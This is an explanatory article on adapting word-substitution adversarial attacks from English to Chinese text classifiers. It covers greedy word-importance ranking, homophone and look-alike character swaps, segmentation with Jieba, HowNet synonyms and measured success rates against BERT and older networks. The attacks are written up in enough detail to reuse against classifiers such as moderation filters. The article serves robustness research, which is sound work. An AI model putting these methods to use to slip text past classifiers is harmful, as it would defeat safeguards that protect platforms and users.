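# Adapting English Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers to Chinese

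## How word-substitution attacks work, and what is different about Chinese

A text classifier is a program that assigns a text one label from a fixed list. It may sort reviews into positive and negative, news items by topic, or forum posts by whether they break the rules. An adversarial example is a text altered so that the classifier mislabels it, although a human reader would still give it the original label. A word-substitution attack automatically produces such texts by replacing a few words and tracking how the classifier's output changes. Researchers run these attacks mostly to measure how robust a classifier is, and sometimes to collect extra training data for it.

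Most early work dealt with English, where spaces separate words and large synonym dictionaries are easy to find. Chinese has no spaces between words, and many of its characters sound alike or look alike. In *Expanding Scope*, Liu, Cai and Qi (2023) asked whether the English attacks still work when Chinese resources replace the English ones. They also built two attacks that exploit the sound and shape of Chinese characters.

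### The problem an attack has to solve

Write x for the original text, F for the victim model (the classifier under attack) and F(x) for the label it assigns. The attacker starts from a text that the model labels correctly and looks for a changed text x′ such that

F(x′) ≠ F(x), subject to Cᵢ(x, x′; εᵢ) for every constraint i.

Each Cᵢ is a yes-or-no test on the pair of texts, such as a test of grammar or meaning, and εᵢ sets how strict the test is. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) uses a version with only one test, Sim(x′, x) ≥ ε, where Sim is a program's score for how similar the two texts are and ε is the minimum score allowed.

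The formula's weak point is that it leaves out the human reader. The text x′ is an adversarial example only if a person would still give it the original label. A program cannot check this directly, so the constraints are used as a substitute for human judgment, and they can fail. *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (Zang, Qi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a model that identifies gender. Changing "she" to "he" will change the model's answer, but it also changes the correct answer, so the attack is invalid.

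An attacker can change an image's pixels by amounts too small to see, but any change to a text is visible. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) therefore defines a successful example by the constraints it meets, and sorts these into four families: the meaning stays the same, the grammar stays sound, the spelling stays close to the original, and a reader has no reason to suspect tampering. Which constraints matter depends on the situation. Even a faithful synonym can be unsuitable if the task is to tell modern from early modern English, because replacing "why" with "wherefore" changes the correct label.

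Nearly all the attacks discussed here are black-box attacks. The attacker can send texts to the victim model and see the labels, usually with a confidence score for each, but cannot see the model's parameters. Each text sent is one query. Because the attacker cannot use the parameters to compute which words most affect the model's output, they have to find those words by trial and error.

### Four parts of an attack

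*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), which describes a software library of the same name, divides every attack into four parts. The goal function determines whether the attack has succeeded. For a classifier, any wrong label normally counts as success. The transformation generates changed versions of the text, and the constraints reject those that differ too much from the original. The search method determines which words to change, in what order, and which changes to keep. In the paper's example, a sentiment model rated the one-line review "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence, then negative with 100% confidence after "spotless" replaced "perfect".

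This division lets researchers change one part of an attack while holding the others fixed. It also shows why a success rate means little unless the attack's constraints are known. Jin and colleagues reported that their attack, TextFooler, succeeded more often than an older attack built on a genetic algorithm. When Morris and colleagues ran both searches under the same constraints, the genetic algorithm had the higher success rate. TextFooler's earlier advantage had come from looser constraints, not from a better search. Morris and colleagues then tightened TextFooler's constraints to match what human judges accept as the same meaning and added a grammar check. Its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%.

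Of the four parts of an attack, the transformation and the constraints are the ones tied to English. The transformation relies on synonym dictionaries and language models, and the constraints rely on lists of function words, grammar tools and programs that compare sentences. The goal function only compares two labels, so it contains no English. The search mostly compares numbers, but it also needs a list of words to work through, a requirement that is easy to overlook in English.

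### A greedy attack, step by step

If each of a text's n words can either stay as it is or be replaced with one of S alternatives, there are (S + 1)ⁿ − 1 possible changed texts. For a 20-word review with five replacements per word, that is about 3.7 quadrillion, far too many to send to a classifier. Half of the 16 attacks in the TextAttack library therefore use a greedy search with word-importance ranking. The attack ranks the words once, then works down the list, making the most damaging change it can find at each word without going back.

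To rank the words, Liu and colleagues replace each word xᵢ in turn with UNK, a placeholder that the model treats as an unknown word, and compute

score(xᵢ) = 1 − (probability of the original label when UNK replaces xᵢ).

A high score means that the model loses much of its confidence without the word.

For example, a classifier might label the review "The service was slow and the food tasted awful" negative with a probability of 0.96 (all numbers in this example are invented). The attack skips "the", "was" and "and" because they are stop words, very common words whose replacement tends to ruin a sentence. It hides the other five words one at a time.

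| Hidden word | Probability of "negative" (invented) | Importance score |
|---|---|---|
| awful | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| slow | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| tasted | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| service | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| food | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The attack begins with "awful". Suppose the transformation proposes "terrible", "dreadful", "ghastly", "awfully" and "delicious". A part-of-speech check rejects "awfully", which is an adverb. A similarity check rejects "delicious", which fits the sentence but reverses its meaning. The attack sends the three remaining versions to the classifier. The probability of "negative" is 0.97 with "terrible", 0.90 with "dreadful" and 0.66 with "ghastly". All three are above one half, so the label does not change. The attack keeps "ghastly", which lowered the probability most, and goes on to "slow".

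Here two candidates pass the checks. "Leaden" lowers the probability to 0.58 and "sluggish" lowers it to 0.44. Since there are only two labels, the model now predicts "positive", and the attack stops with "The service was sluggish and the food tasted ghastly." Any person would read this as a complaint. Two of the nine words have changed, a perturbation rate of 22%. The whole attack took 11 queries, with one for the original, five for the ranking and five for the candidates. If the attack had run out of words before the label changed, it would have counted as a failure.

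The filter matters more than this example suggests. Garg and Ramakrishnan (2020) point out in *BAE* that a language model filling the gap in "the food was ..." may well produce "bad" where the original had "good". This replacement is fluent, and it easily flips the classifier's label because it changes what the sentence claims. When several acceptable candidates for the same word flip the label, both BAE and TextFooler keep the one that leaves the sentence most similar to the original.

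Attacks differ in how they compute a word's importance. TextFooler deletes the word and measures how far the original label's score falls. If the deletion alone flips the label, it adds the rise in the new label's score. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) replaces the word with a mask and also measures the fall from the original score. This ranks the words in the same order as the formula of Liu and colleagues if both use the same placeholder, because the original score is the same for every word in the text. Deletion is a larger departure because it leaves a gap in the sentence. In *SEP-Attack*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) object that removing a word changes the context of all the others and so distorts the estimate. They add that the text keeps changing during the attack, so a ranking made at the start goes out of date. In the example above, "slow" might matter more or less once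 "ghastly" is in the sentence, and a single ranking would miss this. They therefore rank the words again in several rounds, change more of them than the limit allows, and then restore the original words whose return helps the classifier least.

### The English methods and their standing in 2026

The Chinese work draws on four English attacks from 2019 and 2020. TextFooler takes its replacement words from an embedding space, which represents words as points and places synonyms close together. BAE and BERT-Attack take theirs from BERT, a neural network trained to predict hidden pieces of text. Zang and colleagues use HowNet, a dictionary that describes words by small units of meaning. They also replace the greedy search with one that works on many changed versions of the text at once and moves them towards the best version found so far.

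TextFooler and BAE are still standard tests. *RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests a detector of attacked texts against both, as well as against PWWS, which takes synonyms from the English dictionary WordNet, and the stricter version of TextFooler from the reevaluation. *ZeroGAR* (2026), a benchmark for models that classify the nodes of a network from their links and texts, uses TextFooler as its main word-level attack and BAE as one of three others. Neither paper uses BERT-Attack or the HowNet attack.

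BAE is a standard test, but it is not the strongest attack available. Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026), in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, compared it with a new genetic algorithm. In their best case, BAE reduced a classifier's accuracy from 76.8% to 27.6%, and the new attack reduced it to 5.8%. The new attack changed nearly twice as many words, and its texts were slightly less similar to the originals, so part of the gain came from altering the text more.

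### What an attacker needs to know about written Chinese

Written Chinese consists of characters, each of which usually stands for one syllable and has a meaning. A few thousand characters cover ordinary use. A word may be a single character, like 是 ("is"), or several, like 生活 ("life"). In any large vocabulary, most units have more than one character. Li, Shao and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Adversarial Examples in Chinese Texts Using Sentence-Pieces*, listed 60,000 recurring pieces of Chinese text, of which only 9% were single characters, 44% had two characters and 24% had three.

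The meaning of a Chinese word does not always follow from the meanings of its characters. 东西 means "thing", although 东 means "east" and 西 means "west". An attack that replaces individual characters might swap 西 for 南, "south", because the two are close in meaning. The result, 东南, means "southeast", so the swap changes the meaning of the sentence.

To avoid this, an attack has to locate the words, which written Chinese does not separate with spaces. One of the shopping reviews that Liu and colleagues attacked begins 屏幕色彩非常糟糕, roughly "the screen's colour is terrible". These eight characters form four words: 屏幕 (screen), 色彩 (colour), 非常 (very) and 糟糕 (terrible). The attack needs a segmentation program to find the word boundaries before it can rank the words, and any error the program makes carries into every later step.

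Pinyin, the standard spelling of Mandarin in Latin letters, records how a character sounds. Mandarin has four main tones, pitch patterns that distinguish otherwise identical syllables, and pinyin marks them with accents. For example, 妈 (mā) is "mother", 麻 (má) is "hemp", 马 (mǎ) is "horse" and 骂 (mà) is "to scold". Many people type Chinese by entering pinyin, usually without the tones, and then choosing from the characters the software offers. Liu and colleagues note that choosing the wrong one is a common mistake. Readers are therefore used to working out the intended word, and an attacker can exploit this by swapping a character for a homophone. The attack's designer has to decide whether syllables that differ only in tone count as homophones.

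An attacker can also replace a character with one that looks similar. Most characters combine smaller components that recur throughout the script. One component, the radical, often hints at the meaning, and traditional dictionaries file the character under it. Another component often hints at the sound. In 妈 ("mother"), the left side is the radical 女 ("woman"), and the right side, 马, contributes the sound ma. The characters 没 ("not have") and 投 ("throw") have the same right side but different radicals, and a hurried reader could confuse them. Because some shared components signal pronunciation, characters that look alike often sound alike too, so the two kinds of replacement overlap.

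Chinese versions of BERT generally take in text character by character, with a separate vocabulary entry for each, so the entry for 妈 has no built-in link to the entry for 马. The model can learn that the two characters resemble each other only from its training texts, where such mix-ups are rare compared with correct writing. A human reader can therefore recognise the original word when a character has been changed, while the model gets an unrelated symbol.

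### The experiments of Liu, Cai and Qi

Liu and colleagues kept the goal and the greedy search of the English attacks and used Chinese resources for the other two parts. They tested four sources of replacements: HowNet, a multilingual masked language model, characters with the same sound, and characters with a similar shape. A fifth attack, the composite, drew on all four. No attack could change a stop word or change the same word twice. They ran each attack once with only these two rules and once with a third rule that rejected any new text with a sentence-similarity score of 0.9 or below.

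They attacked two models. One was a ready-made BERT model that classifies shopping reviews as positive or negative. The other was RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, which they describe as trained on Chinanews, a collection of summaries and opening paragraphs from a Chinese news site.

| | Shopping reviews | Chinanews |
|---|---|---|
| Victim model | BERT | RoBERTa |
| Labels | positive, negative | seven news topics |
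| Validation accuracy before any attack | 89.80% | 89.71% |
| Texts attacked with each method | 500 | 500 |
| Name of the task in the paper | sentiment classification | entailment |

The attack success rate excludes texts that the model mislabels before any attack. With accuracy near 90%, about 450 of the 500 texts should remain. A success rate around 50% then has a sampling margin of error of nearly five percentage points either way, so a small difference between two methods is weak evidence that one is better. Each task also has only one victim model, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the task and the model.

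The Chinese tutorial for TextAttack, which includes the same four kinds of replacement, shows how attack success is counted. It attacks 20 news headlines with replacements from a masked language model. The attack skipped eight headlines that the classifier had already got wrong and succeeded on five of the other 12, a success rate of 41.67%. One of those five originally reported that North Korea had condemned South Korean troops over anti-North slogans. In the changed version, China condemns Japanese troops over slogans of aggression, and the model's label changes from international news to mainland China politics. The software counts this as a success, but a human reader would say that the news itself had changed and might agree with the new label. The tutorial imported the sentence-similarity check but did not use it in this attack.

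The table uses the word "entailment" incorrectly for the Chinanews model, which classifies news items by topic. Entailment usually means a task on pairs of sentences, in which the model decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The paper describes the dataset as having seven topic labels, one per item, but lists nine, including Taiwan politics and health. TextAttack's tutorial also calls its Chinanews model an entailment model, and lists seven labels: mainland China politics, Hong Kong and Macau politics, international news, financial news, culture, entertainment and sports.

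The second task is therefore news-topic classification, and its results are not evidence about entailment in Chinese. The closer English comparison is AG's News, a four-topic news dataset on which Jin and colleagues tested TextFooler. With seven topics, an attack also has six wrong labels to aim for, and some of the topics are closely related. In one of the paper's examples, the model classifies a report of an anime director's death as entertainment with 67% confidence, and changing a single word switches the label to culture.

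## Choosing the unit to replace: characters, words or longer pieces

Chinese is written without the spaces that mark most word boundaries in English, so an attack on Chinese text must first divide it into units, which can be characters, words or longer pieces. Each later step works on one unit at a time. The ranking hides it, the transformation looks for replacements for it, and the stop-word rule checks it against a list.

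The shopping review quoted earlier, 屏幕色彩非常糟糕 ("the screen's colour is terrible"), has eight characters but four words: 屏幕 / 色彩 / 非常 / 糟糕. Ranking the characters takes eight queries, and ranking the words takes four. If each unit has five possible replacements, there are 1,679,615 changed versions by character and 1,295 by word. The perturbation rate for a single replacement is one in eight by character and one in four by word.

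The choice of unit also affects how the altered text reads. 糟糕 means "terrible", but 糟 alone means something like "spoiled", and 糕 means "cake". If an attack replaces only 糟, a language model filling the gap before 糕 may well suggest 蛋 ("egg"), because 蛋糕 is the everyday word for cake. The review then reads 屏幕色彩非常蛋糕, "the screen's colour is very cake", which makes no sense and no longer expresses the complaint. Replacing 糕 with a character close to it in meaning, such as 饼 ("biscuit"), also fails, because 糟饼 does not mean "terrible" or anything else that fits.

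Liu and colleagues segment the text into words to avoid replacing only part of one. Their HowNet attack changed the whole word 糟糕 to 下乘 ("inferior"). The new sentence is stiff but still a complaint, and the model's label changed from negative (95% confidence) to positive (85%).

The argument for whole words applies only to replacements chosen for their meaning. An attack based on sound or shape can change one character inside a word, because it relies on the reader to recover the original. For example, the homophone attack turned 刺鼻 ("pungent") into 词鼻 (literally "word nose"). Segmentation still matters in such an attack, which ranks words first and then changes a character in the word it has chosen.

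### How Jieba finds words and where it goes wrong

Liu and colleagues use Jieba, an open-source segmentation program. Jieba starts from a dictionary. It finds every run of adjacent characters that matches an entry and links these matches into a graph, in which each path from the start to the end is one way to divide the sentence. It then chooses the most probable path, using word frequencies. In symbols, it looks for the words w₁, ..., wₘ that maximise

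P(w₁) × P(w₂) × ... × P(wₘ),

where P(w) is the frequency of word w divided by the total frequency of all words in the dictionary. Each word's probability is the same whatever stands next to it, so the formula ignores grammar and context. Every extra word also multiplies the product by another small number, which favours divisions into fewer, longer words.

Jieba uses a hidden Markov model to find words missing from its dictionary. This statistical model labels each character as the beginning, middle or end of a word, or as a word by itself. The Viterbi algorithm efficiently finds the most probable sequence of labels, which gives the word boundaries.

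The frequency formula can segment an ambiguous string wrongly. Jieba's documentation gives the example 如果放到post中将出错, "if you put it in post, it will go wrong". 中 ("in") and 将 ("will") are separate words here, but with the hidden Markov model switched off, Jieba joins them into 中将, "lieutenant general". An attack using this segmentation would look for synonyms of "lieutenant general". A user can correct the error by lowering the frequency of 中将, but the change also applies to sentences that really are about a lieutenant general.

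New words cause the opposite error. Until a user adds 云计算 ("cloud computing") to the dictionary, Jieba splits it into 云 ("cloud") and 计算 ("compute"), and an attack might then replace 云 with another weather word. In the same test sentence, Jieba kept the personal name 李小福 whole. Its hidden Markov model can join characters that the dictionary search has left single. The documentation of *Lingua::ZH::Jieba*, a Perl version, shows this with 杭研, the short name of a research institute in Hangzhou, which stays whole with the model on and is split into two characters with it off. The model cannot rejoin 云计算, because the dictionary search has already taken 计算 as a word.

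Even with word segmentation, an attack can replace part of a name. One headline in TextAttack's Chinese tutorial is about the actress 桂纶镁 (Gwei Lun-mei) working in a laundry to prepare for a film role. The attack replaced only the last character of her name, 镁, with 品牌 ("brand"). Together with two other changes, this turned the actress into "the Guilun brand" and changed the classifier's label from entertainment to financial news (99% confidence). The tutorial does not show the segmentation, but Jieba probably split the name, since the change is hard to explain otherwise.

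TextAttack also has to detect that a text is Chinese. It runs each text through the language detector CLD2 and calls Jieba only if the first result is simplified or traditional Chinese. It then puts spaces between Jieba's words and processes the text as it would English. If CLD2 returns another language or fails, TextAttack splits the text only at spaces and punctuation marks. A whole Chinese clause then counts as one word, which leaves a word-substitution attack almost nothing it can replace. CLD2 also reports whether its result is reliable, but TextAttack does not use this information.

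### Which English edits carry over

Some English attacks change characters within words, creating spelling mistakes. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Argot*, examined which of five common English edits work in Chinese. They then built an attack, also called Argot, from the edits that work and some new ones. In the table, "folish" and "fo0lish" are their examples, and the others were added for illustration.

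| English edit | Applied to "foolish" | Closest edit in Argot |
|---|---|---|
| Insert a space | foo lish | Split a character into its components: 妈 becomes 女马 |
| Delete a letter | folish | None |
| Swap two adjacent letters | foolihs | Reorder the characters of a word: 糟糕 becomes 糕糟 |
| Replace a letter with a similar-looking sign | fo0lish | Replace a character with a similar-looking one |
| Replace the word with a neighbour in an embedding space | silly | Replace the word with a synonym from a word list |

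Zhang and colleagues count only reordering and synonym replacement as methods carried over from English. They class splitting characters and substituting similar-looking ones as new, although they describe splitting as similar to inserting a space. Argot's fifth edit, replacing a character with one that sounds similar, has no counterpart among the five English edits.

Deletion is the only edit that Zhang and colleagues drop entirely. A reader who sees "folish" can still recognise "foolish", because a single letter carries no meaning and the rest of the word is enough to identify it. A Chinese character usually carries meaning. They give the example of 不好 ("bad"), made up of 不 ("not") and 好 ("good"). Deleting 不 leaves 好, the opposite of the original. A sentiment classifier would probably change its label, but a human reader would too, so the result is not an adversarial example.

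Attackers also cannot misspell a Chinese character as freely as an English word. In English, they can type "folish" even though it is not in any dictionary. Changing one component of a Chinese character usually produces either a different character or a shape outside the character set, which a computer cannot display or pass to a classifier. An attack that imitates typing errors therefore has to use existing characters.

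### Character-based and word-based victims

The victim model also has to divide the text into units. Zhang and colleagues attacked two older kinds of neural network, a CNN, which picks out short, informative stretches of text, and an LSTM, which processes text in order. They trained a character-based version of each, which takes single characters as input, and a word-based version, which takes words segmented by Jieba. The models classified reviews of hotels, books and electronic products as positive or negative. Training and validation together used about 32,000 reviews. All four models had an accuracy of 89% or 90%.

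*Automatic Generation of Adversarial Readable Chinese Texts* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), a longer journal version, repeats these black-box results and adds a white-box attack, in which the attacker knows the model's parameters. Both papers measure the perturbation rate in characters. Their definition of the success rate does not mention excluding texts the model already mislabelled, so their figures may not be strictly comparable with those of Liu, Cai and Qi.

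| Victim | Black-box: success | Black-box: characters changed | White-box: success | White-box: characters changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character-based CNN | 93.73% | 14% | 99.73% | 10% |
| Word-based CNN | 98.31% | 9% | 97.88% | 13% |
| Character-based LSTM | 99.73% | 13% | 99.93% | 10% |
| Word-based LSTM | 99.05% | 9% | 98.99% | 12% |

In the black-box setting, the attack needed fewer changes to fool the word-based models than the character-based ones. It succeeded more often against the word-based CNN than the character-based CNN, but slightly less often against the word-based LSTM than the character-based LSTM.

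A second black-box experiment showed a larger difference. Argot attacked CNNs that sorted news into five topics, and the attacker chose in advance which wrong topic the model should give. Averaged over the 20 combinations of original and target topic, Argot succeeded 98.0% of the time against the character-based model and 99.4% against the word-based one. It changed about 20% of the characters to fool the character-based model, but only 5% to fool the word-based one. The hardest combination was getting the model to classify education news as sports, where Argot succeeded 84% of the time against the character-based model and 96.6% against the word-based one.

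Liu, Zhang and colleagues suspect that unknown words are the cause. If an attack turns 糟糕 into 糕糟, a word-based model's segmenter no longer finds the word in its dictionary. The model may then receive an unknown word, or two separate characters that rarely appeared as words in its training data. A character-based model still receives 糟 and 糕, only in the wrong order. The successful attacks fit this explanation, since reordering contributed more against word-based models and substituting similar-looking characters contributed more against character-based ones.

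In the white-box attacks on reviews, by contrast, the character-based models were fooled more often and after fewer changes. The unit of the attack may be part of the reason. In the black-box setting, Argot ranked Jieba's words whichever model it attacked, but in the white-box setting it ranked single characters when the victim was character-based, which matched the victim's own units. The white-box ranking may also have been worse for words, since both word-based models resisted it slightly better than the black-box attack, even though the white-box attacker knew more. On news topics, the word-based model was still easier to fool in the white-box setting, where the attack changed about 4% of characters, compared with 11% for the character-based model. The evidence that using characters as input makes a model more robust is therefore fairly good for the news task and mixed for the reviews.

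BERT models were harder to fool than either kind of older network. Argot succeeded against a standard Chinese BERT 81.5% of the time and had to change 37% of the characters. Liu, Zhang and colleagues also attacked a version trained with whole-word masking, which hides all the characters of a word together so that the model learns to predict complete words. Both versions take in single characters. Argot succeeded almost as often against the whole-word version, at 81.2%, and needed to change slightly fewer characters, at 32%.

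Most current large language models instead divide text into frequent sequences of bytes, the units in which computers store text, so a common Chinese word may be a single piece while a rare character takes up several. Replacing a character with a homophone can therefore also change how the model divides the surrounding text. Liu, Zhang and colleagues mentioned byte-level input in 2022 but left open whether it makes a model more robust to attack. Comparing their character-based and word-based models cannot settle that question.

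### Replacing longer pieces

Single characters make poor replacements, and words require a segmenter, which makes mistakes. Li and colleagues tried to avoid both problems with SentencePiece, a program that builds a vocabulary of recurring character sequences, or pieces, from unsegmented text. A piece can extend across the boundaries of dictionary words. Of the 60,000 pieces in their vocabulary, 17% have four characters, like 这个问题 ("this problem"), and another 4% are longer, like 证券投资基金 ("securities investment fund").

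The attack uses a masked language model, the same size as the basic BERT, trained on these pieces so that each prediction is a complete piece. It goes through the text's pieces in the usual order of importance, takes the model's 12 most likely predictions for each, and keeps the one that does the most damage. The model can see the original piece during prediction, which helps keep the suggestions close to the original meaning. A replacement can be longer or shorter than the original. For 今天 ("today"), the candidates include the synonym 今日, the longer 今天的 ("today's") and the single-character short form 今.

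Li and colleagues attacked Chinese BERT models trained on four classification tasks, using 200 texts from each task. They compared their attack with one that replaced characters, using the ordinary Chinese BERT, and one that replaced words, using Jieba and a word embedding. Human judges rated the fluency of the altered texts from 1 to 5. Lower accuracy under attack means a more effective attack.

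| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy under attack: character / word / piece | Fluency: character / word / piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| IflyTek (119 categories) | 60.0% | 9.0 / 10.0 / 11.0% | 4.2 / 4.3 / 4.5 |
| Weibo (8 emotions) | 92.0% | 27.0 / 30.0 / 35.0% | 4.0 / 4.0 / 4.2 |
| Sogou (12 categories) | 93.5% | 15.0 / 16.0 / 18.5% | 3.8 / 3.9 / 4.2 |
| Law34 (34 kinds of court decision) | 93.0% | 10.0 / 11.0 / 12.0% | 4.5 / 4.6 / 4.8 |

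Texts with replaced pieces read best on all four tasks but fooled the classifier least often. Converted into attack success rates, the results are 71% to 89% for characters and 62% to 87% for pieces, counting only texts that the classifier had first labelled correctly. The judges also found that the original label still fitted the changed text in 88% to 94% of cases for characters and 90% to 97% for pieces.

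With 200 texts per task, one percentage point of accuracy is two texts, so only the gap on Weibo is large. The stronger evidence for pieces is that the three units rank in the same order on every task. The word attack took its candidates from an embedding, while the other two took theirs from language models, so comparing it with them doesn't isolate the effect of the unit. Comparing characters with pieces is fairer, and pieces score 0.2 to 0.4 points higher on fluency.

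Li and colleagues argue that the lower success rate matters little, because an attacker can raise it by allowing more candidates per piece. They acknowledge that a longer list is likely to make the texts worse. Matching the character attack's success rate this way might therefore remove some of the fluency advantage. The published comparison keeps the list at 12 candidates, so it doesn't test this.

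A fluent replacement can still change the facts. In one of the court cases, which describes an assault, the attack replaced 打伤 ("injured") with 重伤 ("seriously injured"), and the model's label changed from intentional injury to drunk driving. No reader would choose the new label, so this is a genuine adversarial example. But the text now contradicts itself, because the next sentence reports that a forensic examination found only minor injuries.

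### When the attack and the victim use different units

Chinese BERT reads characters, while the attacks of Liu, Cai and Qi choose words and those of Li and colleagues choose pieces. Replacing a whole word or piece can therefore leave some of the characters in the model's input unchanged. When 今日 replaces 今天, the model still receives 今 in its old place. When 今天的 replaces 今天, it receives both original characters and one more. This may be one reason the piece attack succeeds slightly less often against BERT, although Li and colleagues do not test it. If it is right, the most effective synonyms against a model that reads characters should be those that share no character with the original, such as 下乘 for 糟糕.

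The mismatch also affects the rule against changing stop words. Liu and colleagues attacked a review that begins 不好 ("not good") and then describes a pungent smell and slow delivery. Their homophone attack changed 不好 to 部好 (literally "department good") and changed one character in the word for "pungent". The model's prediction went from negative with 99% confidence to positive with 89% confidence.

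不 and 部 are both pronounced bù, so a Chinese reader can work out that 部好 should be 不好. But the swap removes what Liu and colleagues call a strong negative cue from the model's input and leaves 好 ("good"). For the model, this has much the same effect as deleting 不, an edit that Zhang and colleagues had rejected because it reverses the meaning for readers.

The stop-word rule may have failed to prevent this in the published example because the segmenter kept 不好 together as one word. The stop-word list in the TextAttack tutorial contains 不 and 好, which protects them when they are separate words, but it does not contain 不好, so the attack could change either character in that word. This explanation is an inference, because Liu and colleagues do not show how the review was segmented, and their experiments may have used a different list.

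The same explanation fits a second example, a positive review in which the shape attack changed 不用 ("no need to") to 否用. 不用 is not on the list either. The negations 没 ("not have") and 没有 ("there is no") have no protection at all, because the list contains neither of them. In another review, the shape attack replaced 没 with 投 ("throw").

A designer could close this gap by protecting the character 不 even inside longer words. This would be sensible for replacements by meaning, because a substitute for 不好 or 不用 can easily lose the negation. But it would also rule out some of the most effective replacements by sound, which readers can often still understand.

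### A test in another language

Liu and colleagues are optimistic that their workflow will carry over to other languages if the language-specific parts are replaced, but they say it may be hard to get both a high success rate and fluent text. Tibetan is a useful test because it divides text differently from both English and Chinese. Its letters combine into syllables, which are separated by a mark called a tsheg. A word can have one or more syllables, and no special mark shows where it ends.

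In *Pay Attention to the Robustness of Chinese Minority Language Models!*, Cao, Dawa and colleagues (2023) chose the syllable as their unit, so they needed no segmenter. Their attack replaces a syllable with one of its neighbours in an embedding space. It ranks the syllables to replace by combining the importance of each original syllable with the damage done by its best replacement. They report success rates between 64% and 76% against six classifiers, which were two sizes of a language model called CINO, each trained separately on news titles, full news articles and short texts labelled by sentiment. The titles had an average of 16 syllables, and the attack needed fewer than two edits per title on average.

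These success rates appear to use a non-standard definition. On news titles, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 67% to 31%, a loss of 54% of its correct labels, but the reported success rate is 76%. The figures make sense if Cao and colleagues also attacked texts that the model had already mislabelled and counted every change of label as a success. Because the sentiment task has only two labels, this assumption is enough to calculate the success rates on correctly labelled texts, which would be about 58% and 59%, compared with the reported 64% and 66%.

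Even with this correction, the general method of ranking units and replacing the most important ones clearly works in Tibetan. It is less certain that the results are good adversarial examples. Replacing one syllable of a longer Tibetan word carries the same risk as replacing one character of 糟糕. Cao and colleagues also judged quality by the number of syllables changed and did not ask Tibetan readers whether the texts still made sense or kept their original label.

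## Replacing words by meaning and context

After ranking the words of a text, an attack needs candidates to replace the most important ones. Liu, Cai and Qi took two sources of candidates from English attacks. HowNet, a dictionary that defines words using small units of meaning, supplies words whose definitions are close to that of the original word. A masked language model supplies words that are likely to appear in the same position in the sentence. The two methods produce different errors because HowNet candidates are chosen without using the rest of the sentence, while the model's candidates are predicted without using the original word.

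### How HowNet describes a word

HowNet breaks the meaning of each word into sememes, the smallest units of meaning. "Man", for example, combines human, male and adult, while "boy" combines human, male and child. *OpenHowNet* (2019), which presents a free edition of the dictionary, reports that Zhendong Dong and his son Qiang Dong built HowNet in the 1990s and derived its sememes from the meanings of thousands of Chinese characters. The January 2019 version uses 2,187 sememes to describe 127,266 Chinese words and 104,025 English ones.

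A word with several meanings has a separate entry for each. "Apple" has four entries, for the computer, phone, fruit and tree. Within an entry, the sememes form a tree, with the main one at the root and others that narrow it down. *Incorporating Chinese Characters of Words for Lexical Sememe Prediction* (2018) gives the example of 铁匠 ("blacksmith"). Its root sememe is "human", and the sememes "occupation", "metal" and "industrial" modify it.

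Because HowNet covers both Chinese and English, Zang and colleagues could use it to attack English classifiers. Liu, Cai and Qi present it as a Chinese replacement for WordNet, the English dictionary used in some other attacks, but they didn't need to adapt HowNet. They only had to choose a rule for which words are close enough to swap.

### Turning sememes into a similarity score

Liu and Li (2002), in *Word Similarity Computing Based on How-net*, proposed an influential way to score the similarity of two words from 0 to 1. The sememes themselves form a hierarchy, in which human and animal, for instance, fall under a common heading. If d is the number of steps between two sememes, their similarity is

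α / (d + α), with α = 1.6.

Identical sememes score 1, and sememes two steps apart score 1.6/3.6, or 0.444.

To compare two meanings, Liu and Li split each description into four parts: the main sememe, the other plain sememes, and two kinds of expression that relate the word to something else, such as the action a tool performs. If s₁ to s₄ are the similarities of these parts, the total is

0.5s₁ + 0.2s₁s₂ + 0.17s₁s₂s₃ + 0.13s₁s₂s₃s₄.

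Since s₁ appears in every term, two words with very different main sememes cannot score highly, even if their other details match. If a word has several meanings, the method uses the pair of meanings with the highest score.

For example, in the version of HowNet that Liu and Li used, 男人 ("man") is defined as human, family, male and 女人 ("woman") as human, family, female. The main sememe of both words is human, so s₁ = 1. Of the other sememes, family matches family (1) and male is two steps from female (0.444), so their average, s₂, is 0.722. Neither word has relational expressions, so s₃ and s₄ are both 1. The total is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.722 = 0.861.

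So "man" and "woman" count as very similar. "Man" and "father" score 1.000, "pink" and "green" score 0.861, and "China" and "the United States" score 0.936. These scores suit Liu and Li's purpose, which was to translate sentences by imitating stored examples. To translate "the novel written by Zhang San", a program can follow a stored translation of "the novel written by Li Si", because both are names of people. Liu and Li therefore define similarity as how far two words can replace each other without changing a sentence's structure. They suggest that opposites might also count as fairly similar, since they can often stand in the same place. An attack needs a stricter measure, because swapping "man" for "woman" changes the text's meaning.

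OpenHowNet's software uses a later measure from *An Approach of Hybrid Hierarchical Structure for Word Similarity Computing by HowNet* (Liu, Xu and Zhang, 2013). It compares the sememe trees layer by layer and makes the score negative for words it identifies as opposites. "Man" and "father" now score 0.8904, and "man" and "woman" score −0.9957.

However, the minus sign is unreliable. Liu, Xu and Zhang tested the measure on nearly 3,000 pairs of antonyms and nearly 8,000 pairs of synonyms. Ignoring the sign, half of the antonym pairs scored above 0.9, compared with 66% of the synonym pairs. The better of two versions gave only 966 antonym pairs a minus sign. Even if all 966 scored above 0.9, more than 500 antonym pairs, about one in six, would still have looked like close synonyms. The measure also wrongly treats "pink" and "crimson" as opposites.

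### Taking the five nearest words

Liu, Cai and Qi take the five words most similar to the original as candidates. Five is also the default in TextAttack. Their rule sets no minimum similarity, so a word with only two good synonyms can still get five candidates.

Sememes also do not record how common or formal a word is, both of which affect whether a synonym is usable. With about 2,000 sememes for more than 100,000 Chinese words, many words have the same description, so the score cannot rank an everyday word above a rare one that shares its sememes. The score also does not show which meaning a word has in a given sentence. OpenHowNet's software can list the nearest words separately for each meaning, or only those with a given part of speech, but the attack would first have to work out which meaning or part of speech applies.

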